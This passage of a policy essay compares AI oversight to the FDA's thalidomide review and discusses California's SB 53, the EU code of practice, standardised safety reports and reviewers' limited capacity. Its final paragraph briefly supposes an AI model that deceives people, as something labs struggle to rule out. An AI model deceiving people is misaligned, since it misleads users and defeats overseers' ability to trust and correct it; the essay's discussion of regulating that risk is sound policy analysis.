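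The change followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the US market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its safety data were inadequate. Each time, the 60-day review period started again. She could do this without proving that thalidomide was harmful, which would have taken years, but she had to recognise poor evidence. A less expert reviewer might have let the application through.

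AI law has begun to move in this direction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, asks companies to send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a new model's risks acceptable. The state rules may not last, because Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are drafting a federal framework that would override many state AI laws while adding its own provisions on frontier models, according to Roll Call.

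Standard reports could save reviewers the weeks they spend working out what a company did. Every lab would have to state the same claims, describe its test settings in the same way and hand over the transcripts. If this halved the 112 person-weeks that a full review takes, the EU AI Office's safety unit could review about 15 models a year instead of eight, without hiring anyone.

Disclosure also costs governments very little, but companies may learn to meet the reporting requirements without telling overseers much. Labs have far more people to write safety reports than overseers have to read them, so a longer report can make a weak argument harder to find. A useful rule would require specific claims that evidence could disprove, and would count a missing or vague answer against the company. SB 53 does not require this much. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic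 spends on staff in an hour and a half, and does not make labs wait for approval.

Moving the burden of proof is harder when nobody agrees on what counts as proof. Kelsey could ask for clinical data of a kind that other companies had supplied. An AI reviewer who asks a lab to prove that its model won't deceive people may get 65 pages of reasonable argument and no decisive test. The reviewer could then refuse every application, which no government is likely to support, or accept the best available argument. An overseer would still need a few people as capable as those who wrote the arguments, because otherwise it couldn't tell which ones were good enough to accept.
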